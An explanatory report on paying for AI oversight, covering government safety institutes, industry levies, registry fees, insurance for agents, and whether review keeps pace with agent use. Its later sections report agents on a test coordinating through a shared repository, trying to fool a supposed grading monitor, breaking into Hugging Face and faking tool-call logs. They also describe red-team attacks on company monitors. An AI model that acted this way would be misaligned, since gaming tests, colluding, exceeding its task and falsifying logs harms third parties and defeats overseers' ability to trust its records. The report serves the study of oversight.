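Governments can fund review that no donor wants to support, and all taxpayers share the cost. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI models, has the steadiest funding of this kind. DSIT, Britain's science and technology department, plans to give it £66 million in 2025/26 and £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. If inflation is 2% a year, the last £60 million budget would buy about 6% less than the first.

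Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), is much smaller. Federal Budget IQ reports that Congress set aside "up to" $10 million for it for the 2026 fiscal year, so it could receive less. NIST, its parent agency, wants to raise CAISI's budget from $11 million to $28 million in 2027. The same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes from $843.9 million to $729.2 million. The government's current priorities favour AI, but another administration could move the money elsewhere just as quickly.

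Neither institute scans extensions for registries, though either could easily afford the tokens. Rereading every ClawHub skill daily would cost $615,000 a year, about 6% of CAISI's $10 million budget.

Government money can also come with political conditions. In October 2025 the Python Software Foundation, which runs PyPI, withdrew its application for a $1.5 million US grant because the terms restricted diversity programmes across the whole foundation. In January 2026 Anthropic agreed to give it the same amount over two years. Willison (2026), in *Anthropic invests $1.5 million in the Python Software Foundation*, called the gift outstanding news given the earlier withdrawal. This money for PyPI's security came from a company whose products depend on Python rather than from the government.

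### A compulsory levy

A levy makes the companies that create the need for oversight pay for it, and none of them can opt out. The United States set up such a system for auditors after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the firms that audit public companies. Its budget was about $400 million in 2025, around forty times what Congress allowed for CAISI in 2026.

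The PCAOB gets most of its money from audited companies, not from their auditors. Companies with a higher market value pay more. A company can't choose its auditor's inspector or withhold the fee because it dislikes a finding. The AI equivalent would be a charge on businesses that deploy agents, which would fund checks on the firms that review those agents.

A body funded by a levy still faces political risk. The Securities and Exchange Commission must approve the PCAOB's budget every year, and the budget it approved for 2026 was about 9% smaller. In 2025 the House of Representatives also voted to abolish the board and move its work into the Commission, though the provision failed in the Senate.

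Under its Digital Services Act, the European Union charges very large online platforms for the cost of supervising them. The fee depends on how many users a platform has in the EU and can't exceed 0.05% of the provider's worldwide annual net income. A provider with €10 billion in net income pays at most €5 million, while one that makes a loss pays nothing, however many users it has. Copying this rule for AI would be a mistake, because an AI company can spend heavily on new models, lose money for years and still need a lot of supervision.

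Meta and TikTok challenged their fees in court. In September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set them, because the European Commission had set out how to count users in the wrong kind of legal act. The court didn't reject the fee itself, and it left the charges in place for up to a year while the Commission corrected the procedure. Lawmakers who want an AI levy could avoid this dispute by putting the formula in the law itself.

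New York may become an early test of a levy on AI developers. The state's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January, places an AI oversight office inside the Department of Financial Services. The department already charges the banks and insurers it supervises for its operating costs, and the amended act appears to similarly divide the new office's costs among large frontier developers. If the office cost $10 million a year and ten developers split the bill equally, a developer at the act's $500 million revenue threshold would pay $1 million, or 0.2% of its revenue.

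### Charges on heavy users

Registries can instead charge the companies that use them most. At Maven Central, 1% of internet addresses accounted for 83% of the bandwidth, according to an article listed in Security Boulevard's *Open is Not Costless*. The registry now temporarily blocks some of its heaviest downloaders, for up to 30 days if they keep exceeding the limits.

Sonatype's *Clarifying Maven Central Publisher Tiers and Commercial Use* (2026) explains that, since October 1, Maven Central has required a paid plan from publishers that exceed its free limits without an exemption, and from anyone who publishes software to support a commercial product. A company that publishes a free MCP server to connect agents to its paid service would probably have to pay, while a hobbyist would not. This avoids the main problem with a flat submission fee.

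Setting the price is harder. Sonatype acknowledges in *An Update on Maven Central Publisher Pro* (2026) that the number and size of a publisher's files are poor measures of commercial value. It had also wanted to avoid charging by downloads, because publishers can't control how popular their software becomes, but many publishers expected download-based pricing. If Sonatype charges too much, companies could leave and set up thousands of separate registries, each needing its own reviewers.

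Michael Winser, a co-founder of Alpha-Omega, has pointed out that customers can also avoid bandwidth fees by keeping their own copies of packages, and subscription fees by sharing subscriptions. Keeping copies is partly welcome, since it reduces the load on the registry.

The Eclipse Foundation's Open VSX may be the closest model for agent registries. It supplies extensions to AI coding tools such as Cursor and Google's Antigravity. In April the Eclipse Foundation (2026) introduced a paid service for companies that build Open VSX into their products, priced by the number of requests they send per second. Amazon's cloud division, Google and Cursor were the first customers, and individual developers still pay nothing. Monthly downloads were over 300 million at the time and have since passed 600 million, according to the Eclipse Foundation's *Open VSX 1.0.0*.

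The foundation says this income will also help keep the registry secure. But the service it sells comes with a promise of 99.95% availability, which allows about four hours of downtime a year, and no target for how many malicious extensions are caught. Paying customers notice an outage at once but may never notice a missed attack. A registry funded this way needs to set aside part of the income for review, or most of it may be spent on reliability.

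### Paying for independent evaluators

| Source of money | Example | Approximate size | Who can reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Donations | Alpha-Omega | More than $7 million a year | Each donor |
| General taxation | UK AI Security Institute | £60 million a year | The government |
| Compulsory levy | PCAOB | $400 million in 2025 | The Securities and Exchange Commission and Congress |
| Charges on heavy users | Open VSX | Depends on customers' traffic | Customers who leave |

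Independence matters most when the reviewer judges a large AI company. Anthropic has said that pooled funding would be better than paying its evaluator directly. In Gujarat, auditors reported more truthfully under a system that included payment from a central pool. The Federation of American Scientists' clearinghouse is the most developed of the 2026 proposals for AI, but joining would be voluntary. Anthropic has also suggested that an independent body of companies and public institutions might eventually take over work like Project Glasswing.

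The sums needed are affordable. If AI developers had combined annual revenue of $100 billion, a 0.1% levy would raise $100 million a year, about nine times CAISI's current budget. If Anthropic redirected half of what it expects to invest in its arrangement with Accenture to a shared pool, the pool would have a larger annual budget than the UK AI Security Institute, at no extra cost to Anthropic.

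The companies that fund the pool could still influence whoever runs it. Agentic AI Foundation's *Members* lists a $350,000 platinum membership with a guaranteed seat on the governing board and influence over strategy and the budget. This is reasonable for a standards project, whose members have to agree on how their products connect, but it would be a poor way to fund evaluators because the companies under review could cut the budget after a bad report.

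A pool can limit this influence by keeping contributors off the board that chooses evaluators and by fixing their payments several years ahead. If five companies each supplied a fifth of the money and could leave at any time, an evaluator would risk losing 20% of its budget by offending one of them. With a five-year commitment, a company that disliked a report in the first year would have to keep paying for four more years.

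## Can insurance pay for oversight?

An insurer has a direct financial reason to care about oversight, because it pays when an agent it covers does damage. In principle, it can charge a business today for a loss that might happen years from now.

1. The insurer agrees to cover certain losses that a deployer's agents cause. The deployer usually still pays the first part of each loss, called the deductible, and anything above the policy's limit.
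2. The insurer estimates the average yearly loss and adds its expenses and profit. The total is the premium.
3. It asks how the deployer supervises its agents. It may then refuse cover, make monitoring a condition, or charge less to deployers that monitor.
4. The deployer pays for monitoring now because that lowers its premium.
5. When an agent causes a loss, the insurer investigates and adjusts its prices and conditions.

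Insurance doesn't remove the cost of review. Even an insurer that supplies a monitor for free recovers the cost through premiums, and the deployer passes the premiums on to its customers where it can.

Suppose a company's agents cause average losses of $200,000 a year, and an AI monitor costing $50,000 a year would cut them by 30%, or $60,000. Without insurance, the company would gain $10,000 a year by buying the monitor. With full insurance, the insurer saves the $60,000, so the company's decision depends on how much its premium would fall. The table leaves out the insurer's expenses and profit.

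| Share of the $60,000 returned | Premium | Premium plus monitor | Effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | $140,000 | $190,000 | Gains $10,000 |
| Five-sixths | $150,000 | $200,000 | None |
| Half | $170,000 | $220,000 | Loses $20,000 |
| None | $200,000 | $250,000 | Loses $50,000 |

The company gains only if the insurer returns more than five-sixths of the saving. If premiums don't depend on monitoring, insurance therefore makes a company less likely to buy monitoring, a problem economists call moral hazard. Having the company share the losses reduces this problem. If it bears half of every loss, it saves $30,000 directly and breaks even if the insurer returns two-thirds of the other $30,000.

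If the insurer waits a year before lowering the premium, the company starts $50,000 behind and needs five more years to catch up, even with the full discount.

The insurer may also struggle to tell whether the monitor works. If the $200,000 consists of ten claims of $20,000, the monitor prevents three claims a year, but the number of claims would often vary that much by chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the insurer would need a year of claims from about 15 customers with the monitor and 15 without. If the $200,000 is instead the average annual cost of one $20 million disaster every hundred years, the insurer would need about 15,000 customers in each group. For rare disasters, the insurer has to test the monitor directly instead of waiting for claims.

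### What insurers sell in late 2026

Many business insurance policies don't mention AI. Regulation Tomorrow's *Silent AI risks finally make some noise* (2026) calls the result "silent AI" exposure, meaning risks that a policy neither explicitly covers nor excludes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to agents may sit in conventional policies, according to Rosanes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. This industry report brings together staff of insurers, brokers, research institutes, Anthropic and OpenAI. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies and insures agents and would profit if businesses bought specialist cover.

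Some insurers are excluding AI from their general liability policies. Verisk, whose standard forms many American insurers use, introduced exclusions for generative AI in January 2026. The definition, quoted in Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, covers any machine-based system that is trained on data and can create content or responses, including code. An agent built on a language model clearly fits. According to the law firm Fenwick, the exclusion removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal or advertising injury arising from generative AI.

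That would matter to a factory whose agent controls machinery. It would matter less to the shop owner whose agent deleted the product photographs, because general liability insurance pays for harm to other people and the standard form already excludes lost electronic data.

*The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, reports that more than 60 property and casualty insurers filed for AI exclusions this year. It also cites a news report that state regulators had approved over 80% of such requests. However, *Old policies for new technology*, from the law firm Ropes & Gray, notes that several insurers have said they have no current plans to use the exclusions they filed. Renewals will show how many change their minds. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in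 AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes a prediction that insurers will rapidly adopt the exclusions in most types of policy.

Other insurers are adding cover for agents. Cyber insurers had spent years defining a hack, as Rooprai and Saini (2026) explain in *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies*. They have had to rethink what counts as an insured event because an agent can wipe a database with its own valid login, without hacking anything.

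| Product | What it covers | Announced limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cowbell AI Liability Insurance, from January 2027 | Agents' mistakes and manipulation, including lost funds and runaway usage charges | Not announced |
| Cowbell Prime One | AI incidents, as part of a cyber policy for larger firms | $10 million |
| Armilla AI's liability policy | AI liability, including autonomous agents | $25 million |
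| Coalition's AI endorsements | AI errors and hijacked AI accounts, as additions to existing policies | Not announced |

The limits for Prime One and Armilla's policy come from Cowbell and Armilla AI (2026). According to CSIS, the highest limits in the specialist market are $25 million to $50 million per customer.

Cowbell's new policy is the closest match to the risks of agents. It pays after an "AI Incident", which can include an agent exceeding its authorised scope or acting without required approval, according to Insurance Journal's *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs* (2026). An order for five hundred T-shirts instead of fifty might qualify. Card rules would probably leave that loss with the cardholder, but a deductible could easily exceed it. To claim, the shop owner would have to show what the agent was allowed to do, so a policy like this gives deployers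 a reason to keep clear instructions and logs, even if it doesn't require anyone to review them.

Coalition, a rival, argues against separate AI policies. It wants cyber and technology policies to cover AI explicitly, as Insurance Journal's *Markets/Coverages* (2026) reports. Combining the risks is simpler for customers and leaves fewer gaps between policies. But it could hide what the insurer charges to cover agents, making it harder for customers to tell whether better monitoring had earned a discount.

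Cowbell has not announced a price, and insurers generally quote business customers individually, so outsiders can't check whether any insurer returns five-sixths of the savings from monitoring. Some evidence suggests that insurers look at oversight before they sell cover. CSIS reports that underwriters at Beazley, a specialist insurer, ask structured questions about AI governance as a condition of cover. Munich Re insures the performance of a mortgage-screening tool that it evaluated itself.

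### What AIUC-1 asks for

AIUC-1 is the most detailed attempt to connect insurance with testing of agents. AIUC launched it in 2025, and AIUC co-founder Rune Kvist compared it to car safety, where independent bodies run the crash tests rather than carmakers such as Toyota (Fortune, 2025). A company that sells an agent applies for a certificate. External auditors examine the company's controls once a year, and AIUC runs technical tests and then decides whether to issue the certificate.

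The July 2026 version requires outside tests at least every three months, according to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, which it sent to the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities. The tests look for:

- harmful answers, including deception and dangerous advice
- answers outside the agent's intended purpose
- invented information
- tool calls that exceed the agent's authority or reach restricted data
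- other serious risks that the customer has defined.

Attack tests, such as attempts to plant hostile instructions, also happen quarterly. Companies must log what the agent does. But several measures closest to day-to-day review are optional, including monitoring across risk categories, flagging high-risk outputs for a person, and letting users intervene in real time. AIUC-1 does call for alerts when agents try to reach unauthorised systems, which is a narrower kind of monitoring.

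Money spent on meeting the standard therefore goes more to regular inspections than to continuous review. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a day takes about 900,000 between quarterly tests. Those tests could miss harm that occurs once in 100,000 actions, and the company might replace the underlying model the day after passing. AIUC recognises the second problem and recommends that financial firms reassess an agent after material changes to its model, tools, permissions or instructions.

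In *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification*, the security specialist Lenny Zeltser questions how much the certificate is worth. He points out that the company under review chooses which agent to certify and which auditor to hire, much as Gujarat's factories did. AIUC also writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells the insurance. Zeltser compares this to bond issuers paying for their own ratings.

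AIUC's founders answer that they would lose money if certified agents failed, because AIUC insures those agents. The strength of that safeguard depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears itself. If it passed most of the risk to other insurers and kept a commission, it would earn more by certifying more agents, and a large claim would mainly damage its reputation. Those insurers would then have more reason than AIUC to want strict tests.

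### Do insurers act as regulators?

The legal scholars Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue argued in *Outsourcing Regulation* (2012) that insurers can sometimes regulate safety better than governments. Insurers see claims from thousands of customers, can adjust prices and conditions quickly, and lose business to competitors if they set pointless rules. LawAI, a research institute on law and AI, applies the same reasoning to AI, noting that car insurers offer safety training and devices that record how a customer drives. An agent's logs could give insurers similar information, if deployers were willing to share them.

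Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argue in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022) that insurers often lack the incentive or the information to reduce risk. If an insurer pays to find out which precautions work, rivals may copy the findings, and a customer it has paid to make safer may leave at the next renewal. Insurers can also profit from covering a dangerous activity if they price it correctly. If competition keeps an insurer's profit at 5% of premiums, halving every customer's losses eventually halves its premiums, and so its profit.

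History partly supports both sides. CSIS describes how fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896 and car insurers funded the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, whose crash tests changed car design. In these cases, insurers solved the copying problem by paying for the research together. But fire codes gained legal force only when state and local governments adopted them, so the insurers weren't regulating alone.

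Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and the evidence from it is mixed. CSIS says that for years corporate security in practice depended on what cyber underwriters required. It also says that the market took about 20 years to mature and never built a way to verify customers' security, so insurers could price the risk but couldn't make customers reduce it. Both claims can be true if insurers required precautions but rarely checked whether customers had taken them.

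After ransomware claims rose around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication, which asks users for a second proof of identity as well as a password. The requirement probably helped the practice spread, though the attacks themselves also gave companies a reason to adopt it. A 2022 court case showed the weakness of relying on customers' own statements about their security. The insurer Travelers sued to cancel the policy of a customer that had stated it used multi-factor authentication. Travelers said it learned only after a ransomware attack that this was largely untrue.

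Premiums were also a weak incentive. In a 2019 study, Sasha Romanosky, later a co-author of *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, and colleagues examined cyber policies filed with American state regulators. Some insurers adjusted the premium for a customer's security practices, but others charged a flat rate. A customer on a flat rate gets none of the saving back, as in the last row of the premium table.

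Cyber insurers could ask for a precaution that was cheap and known to work. AI review is harder to assess with a question on a form, because two reviewers with the same job can differ greatly in what they catch. An insurer that asked only whether a deployer uses an AI reviewer would give deployers a reason to buy the cheapest one. To find out how well a reviewer works, the insurer would have to run its own test cases through it or pay someone else to test it. AIUC-1 offers roughly this kind of outside testing for the agents themselves.

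### Why agents are hard to insure

Insurers set prices from past losses, and AI agents have a short history. Their makers also replace the models so often that last year's claims may be a poor guide to the risks of this year's product. CSIS cites an assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research group, which tested generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk. Generative AI failed three: the size of the largest possible loss, the predictability of loss frequency, and the insurer's ability to learn what its customer is doing. If the insurer can't tell careful deployers from careless ones, it has to charge them the same, and the careful ones may decide the policy isn't worth buying.

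Even after a loss, the cause may be unclear. *The New Liability Surface of AI Agents*, from the Casualty Actuarial Society, gives the example of an OpenClaw agent that deleted the inbox of Summer Yue, a director at Meta's AI laboratory. It was hard to reconstruct what had happened and why, because the records contained little detail and an agent can behave differently when it repeats a task.

**Many customers can fail at once.** Insurance works by pooling risks that are mostly independent. Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. On average, it pays out $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, the total will almost never exceed $30 million in a year. If every customer's agent runs on the same model and a single flaw makes them all fail, the average is still $10 million, but the insurer owes $1 billion in about one year out of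 a hundred.

The insurer would need investors to put up that money in advance. If they wanted 8% a year for the risk, the insurer would have to collect another $80 million annually, and the average premium would rise from $10,000 to $90,000 before expenses. Real failures would fall between these extremes, because customers give their agents different tools and permissions.

Requiring everyone to use the same AI reviewer could make this worse. Average losses would fall, but an attack that the reviewer didn't recognise would hit many customers at once. AIUC similarly warns that relying on a few testers or methods in its own business can create "correlated false confidence." An insurer could reduce the problem by accepting several different reviewers and limiting how many customers depend on each one.

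**Liability is often unclear.** A deployer may blame the agent's developer, who may answer that the deployer gave the agent too much access. Rosanes reports that such disputes are likely, and they could leave insurers on both sides paying lawyers. It can also be unclear how to count claims, a problem Francis-Pike, Dias and Donovan raise for professional liability policies. Suppose an agent makes the same mistake with 500 clients, costing each one $1,000, and the policy has a $10,000 deductible per claim. The insurer pays $490,000 if the mistakes count as one claim, but nothing if they count as 500, because each loss is then below the deductible.

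**The largest losses would exceed the available cover.** *Underwriting the Agent Economy* includes a scenario with about $100 billion in direct losses, at least 2,000 times the highest limits that CSIS found in the specialist market. Insurance also falls short for the companies that build the models. CSIS says OpenAI reportedly has cover of about $300 million, and that Anthropic agreed to pay a $1.5 billion copyright settlement from its own funds.

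A coverage limit also weakens the insurer's incentive to pay for review. An insurer with a $25 million limit bears only 2.5% of a $1 billion loss. In the earlier model of how much review a payer buys, that insurer would accept 40 times as much risk of such a loss as a payer that bore all of it. The deployer should have an incentive to prevent the rest of the loss, but a small company would go bankrupt long before it paid $975 million.

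### Capped policies, compulsory cover and backstops

Capped policies are still useful because they make an uncertain risk small enough for an insurer to accept, and the insurer then collects claims data that could support higher limits later. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* argues that limits could reach the billions by 2030 if the industry coordinates on incident data, standards, monitoring and claims. Limits would have to rise at least twentyfold in about four years, and many insurers are still deciding whether to cover AI at all.

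Governments could also make insurance compulsory. Massachusetts required car insurance in 1927, and every other American state except New Hampshire eventually followed. A requirement keeps careful deployers in the insurance pool and gives victims someone who can pay.

It could also give deployers an incentive they lack today. In the earlier example of an agent that leaked customers' addresses, a $500 review wasn't worth buying because the customers, not the shop, bore $20,000 of the loss. If the shop had to compensate them and carry insurance for that liability, the same review would save its insurer $18,000 on average, because it stops 90% of leaks. That saving would justify a large discount on the shop's premium.

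Compulsory cover works only if the law makes the shop liable, because a liability insurer owes nothing when the victims have no claim. It would also let insurers block an activity by refusing to cover it. CSIS argues that for many businesses an activity without insurance is already close to prohibited, and a legal requirement would make it illegal. A government could start with agents that move money or handle sensitive records, where the harm is easier to measure, and require modest coverage limits that insurers can offer.

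The usual proposal for losses that no insurer can carry is a government backstop. After the attacks of September 11, 2001 caused more than $40 billion in insured losses, insurers restricted terrorism cover until the American government agreed to share future losses. Under the current programme, the government pays 80% of an insurer's losses above a deductible, up to a national cap of $100 billion a year.

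A backstop makes cover available but weakens the incentive to prevent losses. Suppose the monitor from the first example prevented $60,000 a year of losses of which the government would pay 80%. The insurer would save only $12,000, so it would have no reason to offer a discount that covered the monitor's $50,000 cost. The terrorism programme also charges insurers nothing in advance, so a company that reduces the government's risk gets no reward for it.

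The Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which governs nuclear accidents, handles this better. Each reactor operator buys private insurance, and if an accident costs more than that insurance covers, all the operators have to contribute to a shared fund. Every operator therefore has a financial interest in the others' safety. CSIS wants Congress to prepare a similar layered scheme for catastrophic AI losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that the companies building the most advanced models could own an insurer together, and that insurers could sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens.

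Joint ownership would give AI companies a reason to inspect one another, though they would be reluctant to show competitors their unreleased models. An outside inspector could do this instead. CSIS proposes that governments license independent organisations to verify how companies manage AI risks, so that insurers don't have to rely on questionnaires. As they did for crash tests, insurers could pay for the inspections from a common fund, which would stop the inspected companies from choosing the most lenient inspector.

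## Is oversight keeping pace with agents, or is it being rationed?

Spending on review may grow more slowly than the use of agents, no matter who pays. "Keeping pace" could mean that a company spends a steady share of its agent budget on review, checks a steady share of its agents' actions (coverage), checks each one as thoroughly as before (depth), or lets through no more harm per action than before. A company can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

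Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and a company's agents become much busier in a year while tokens get cheaper.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' actions | 1,000,000 | 4,600,000 |
| Spending on agents | $100,000 | $276,000 |
| Spending on AI review | $5,000 | $8,280 |
| Review as a share of agent spending | 5% | 3% |
| Share of actions reviewed | 50% | 90% |
| Share of harmful actions caught, among those reviewed | 90% | 80% |
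| Harmful actions that get through | 550 | 1,288 |
| Harmful actions that get through, per 10,000 actions | 5.5 | 2.8 |

In the second year, the company reviews far more actions but saves money by having the reviewer read less text each time, so the reviewer misses more. Review gets a smaller share of the budget and total harm more than doubles, although coverage rises and each action is about half as likely to do undetected harm. Harm per action matters most to someone deciding whether to use an agent for one task, while a regulator has more reason to care about the total.

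### The few direct measures

Anthropic has published one of the few figures on how oversight has changed over time. In a report on its own workforce, it found that the share of agent sessions spent managing, monitoring and checking other agents rose from 10% to 22% in six months. For every 100 sessions of other work, supervision rose from about 11 sessions to 28.

Supervision inside Anthropic therefore seems to have grown faster than the work being supervised. But managing an agent includes giving it tasks, which isn't review, and one session can use far more tokens than another. The share would also rise if agents had become harder to supervise, in which case 22% might provide no more safety than 10% did before.

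Spending ratios are difficult to compare because they may count only computing or only people's time. Anthropic's conversation classifiers add roughly 1% to the computing needed to run a model, while McKinsey attributes 70 to 75% of the variable costs of a bank's agent to human oversight.

Coverage depends on what a company thinks needs review. In OpenAI's illustration of Codex, 7.2% of actions went to the reviewer because the sandbox allowed the rest. That is enough only if the sandbox contains the other 92.8%.

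A company that sells access to a model may not know how many agent sessions there are to review. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* explains that the company has no reliable way to group customers' separate requests into sessions. It can check each request on its own, but a goal split across several requests is then harder to spot. Anthropic can see whole sessions in Claude Code, its own product, so it can much more easily measure what share of them is reviewed.

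Depth is easier to test, because an outsider can try to get past the reviewer. METR has done this with the systems that two companies use to monitor their own agents. In March, one of its employees finished three weeks of attacks on part of Anthropic's internal monitoring, having found several new vulnerabilities. In October, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a number of new vulnerabilities after three weeks of testing OpenAI's monitoring. One or two people could therefore find vulnerabilities within weeks, but they were skilled and looking on purpose, so their success doesn't show how often an ordinary agent evades monitoring.

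### An attack that OpenAI noticed late

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs how it happened.

OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents a test called ExploitGym. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret string, called the flag. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40% of the programs can't be broken into that way, which would mean many agents had an impossible task. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart, but they all installed software from the same internal repository, and some discovered they could leave messages there by creating folders with long names.

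About 1,200 agents used the main message board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. They soon worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. But they believed a second model would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had got its flag the wrong way, so they looked for ways to fool that model. About 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face, mostly to look for clues about how the scoring worked.

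OpenAI had no such model reading the transcripts. The agents could have submitted the calculated flags and received full marks.

There had been a warning on July 4, when agents put so much traffic through the repository that it failed. OpenAI opened a security investigation the next day. It paused several tests, dealt with a flaw that had given agents administrator access, and switched to a fresh copy of the repository, which erased the messages left by earlier agents. It approved a restart on July 7, and by July 8 new agents were leaving each other messages.

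The attack peaked between July 11 and 13, and Hugging Face disclosed it on July 16. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day as a concerned customer to ask whether its data was affected. On July 19, an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity, and on July 20 OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible for the attack. The July 19 alert may have concerned something other than the Hugging Face attack, because agents had also been breaking into OpenAI's own systems between July 13 and 19.

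Evidence of the attack was already in the logs. One agent's recorded reasoning on finding the message board began "OH MY GOD!", and others discussed the attack and recognised that it went beyond their task. OpenAI's half-hour reviews of its staff's coding agents may not have applied to agents taking a test. If they didn't, a figure of 100% coverage for the staff's agents would have been accurate but would have excluded the agents that did the most damage.

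### Six days with 1,300 transcripts

OpenAI let outsiders investigate while its own inquiry was still under way. Two METR employees and a Redwood Research employee working for METR spent a total of six days at OpenAI over three visits.

For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. The team said in a draft report that this set was incomplete. OpenAI then ran a simpler search for agents that had used the message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the team already had. This brought the total to about 1,300. Most were very long, often many millions of tokens each.

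If the transcripts averaged 5 million tokens each, they held 6.5 billion tokens in total, or almost 5 billion words. One person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours every day would need about 110 years to finish them. The team therefore had to give most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI at first let the team use 40 million tokens a minute, then raised the limit to 180 million on the second visit and 400 million on the third. Putting one new question to every transcript would have taken nearly three hours at the first limit and about 16 minutes at the last. On a two-day visit, the limit largely determines how many ideas a team can test.

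METR estimates that it used roughly $400,000 in credits, which OpenAI provided free. OpenAI's Sol model currently lists at $2 per million tokens, so reading 6.5 billion tokens once costs $13,000, and $400,000 would pay for about thirty readings. The three investigators' time on site would have cost less than $9,000 at the $60 an hour used earlier. People accounted for 98% of the cost in the earlier example of reviewing a million actions, but here the tokens cost more than forty times as much as the hours on site, because three people could check so little of what their AI reviewers did.

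METR reports that its AI reviewers wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, which were often hard to understand and often failed to highlight the most important findings. At 500 words a page, just reading a thousand pages would take one person more than 30 hours. The errors the team caught included one reviewer leaving out a large amount of data when preparing a chart and another inventing differences between two sets of transcripts.

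The reviewers also tended to see events from the attacking agent's point of view. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to private Hugging Face code and described the change as something harmless. The AI reviewer's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the team asked a second AI reviewer, it suggested that the first account might have overstated how worrying the behaviour was, because the other agents on the message board had approved it.

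METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to investigate the attacking agents, about 5% of which ran on the same model. METR found no sign that its AI reviewers had lied, but it could not rule this out and isn't confident it would have noticed. It thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the reviewers' errors.

Some evidence was also missing. METR believes it had a little over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had experimented with faking tool calls, making the log show a different command from the one that ran. All the fakes METR found were small and obvious, but better ones would have been harder to find. The investigation did not cover the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

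More money would have paid for a deeper inquiry. METR has estimated that a rigorous two-month inquiry would cost over $10 million, at least 25 times what it spent on tokens. OpenAI's inquiry was on that scale. According to Fortune's *The Hugging Face hack is now a PR crisis* (2026), OpenAI had used 3 million hours on its AI chips by early August, worth between $4 million and $15 million, and had used AI to scan more than 7 billion logs. Fortune's best guess of $7 million works out at about a tenth of a cent per log, enough for only a very brief review of each.

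Albergotti (2026), in *Humans can't fight AI with AI*, treats the investigation as a real-world test of the idea that people will have plenty of AI on their side against rogue agents, and concludes that the idea fell short. That is a fair reading of the errors, but METR also says it could not have done a comparable investigation in the time available without AI. The case is stronger evidence against relying on AI reviewers alone than against using them at all. It can't show how well AI reviewers would do with ten times as many people checking their work.

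### Evaluators who are short of people

Investigators also ration their work by choosing which incidents to examine. METR wants AI companies to log every incident in which an agent clearly acts against its users' or developers' intentions, but to investigate only the most serious ones in depth, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across the major AI companies. Investigating two dozen of them at $10 million each would cost $240 million. METR raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, which would pay for seven such inquiries if it spent the money on nothing else.

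This kind of triage depends on recognising a serious incident early. On July 4, the visible problem at OpenAI was a repository that had stopped working, and few companies would prioritise that for a $10 million investigation. A log of minor incidents is still useful because people can revisit it when a later incident makes an earlier one look more important.

Other reviews are shallow because the reviewers see little. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* "relatively lightweight" and say they based it only on Anthropic's internal report. They agreed to the terms of the review before Anthropic offered evaluators fuller access, and they expect later reviews to have different terms.

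Fuller access helps but doesn't remove all doubt. In its later assessment of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic, METR saw far more evidence, but much of it could plausibly be interpreted in several ways, and researchers at both organizations remained very unsure what it meant.

Haggstrom's *The situation we are in* quotes a statement that METR, other independent organisations and the AI companies' own safety teams feel "woefully under-resourced". According to the statement, they are struggling to keep up with work that includes building tests, responding to developers' safety claims, and carrying out the assessments that companies and governments request. The complaint is believable, because three people had six days to investigate an attack by 700 agents, although people who depend on donations have a reason to say they need more money.

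### Other reviewers that AI has overloaded

AI has also increased the number of software flaw reports and research papers that people submit for review. These reviewers don't check agents, so they offer only a parallel, but they have had to ration their reviews sooner and more openly than those who oversee agents.

NIST, the American standards agency, keeps a public database of known software vulnerabilities. In 2026 it changed its analysis policy so that its staff could concentrate on a smaller group of them. An agent registry could similarly review its most popular extensions first. Attackers would then have a reason to hide malicious extensions among the unpopular ones, though fewer people would install them. People who depend on rarely used extensions would get the least protection.

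The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their bug bounty, which had paid people for reporting security flaws. The payments had also encouraged people to send large numbers of worthless AI-written reports. Ending the bounty removes that incentive, but also the reward for someone who would have spent a week finding a real flaw. A submission fee for agent extensions has the same weakness.

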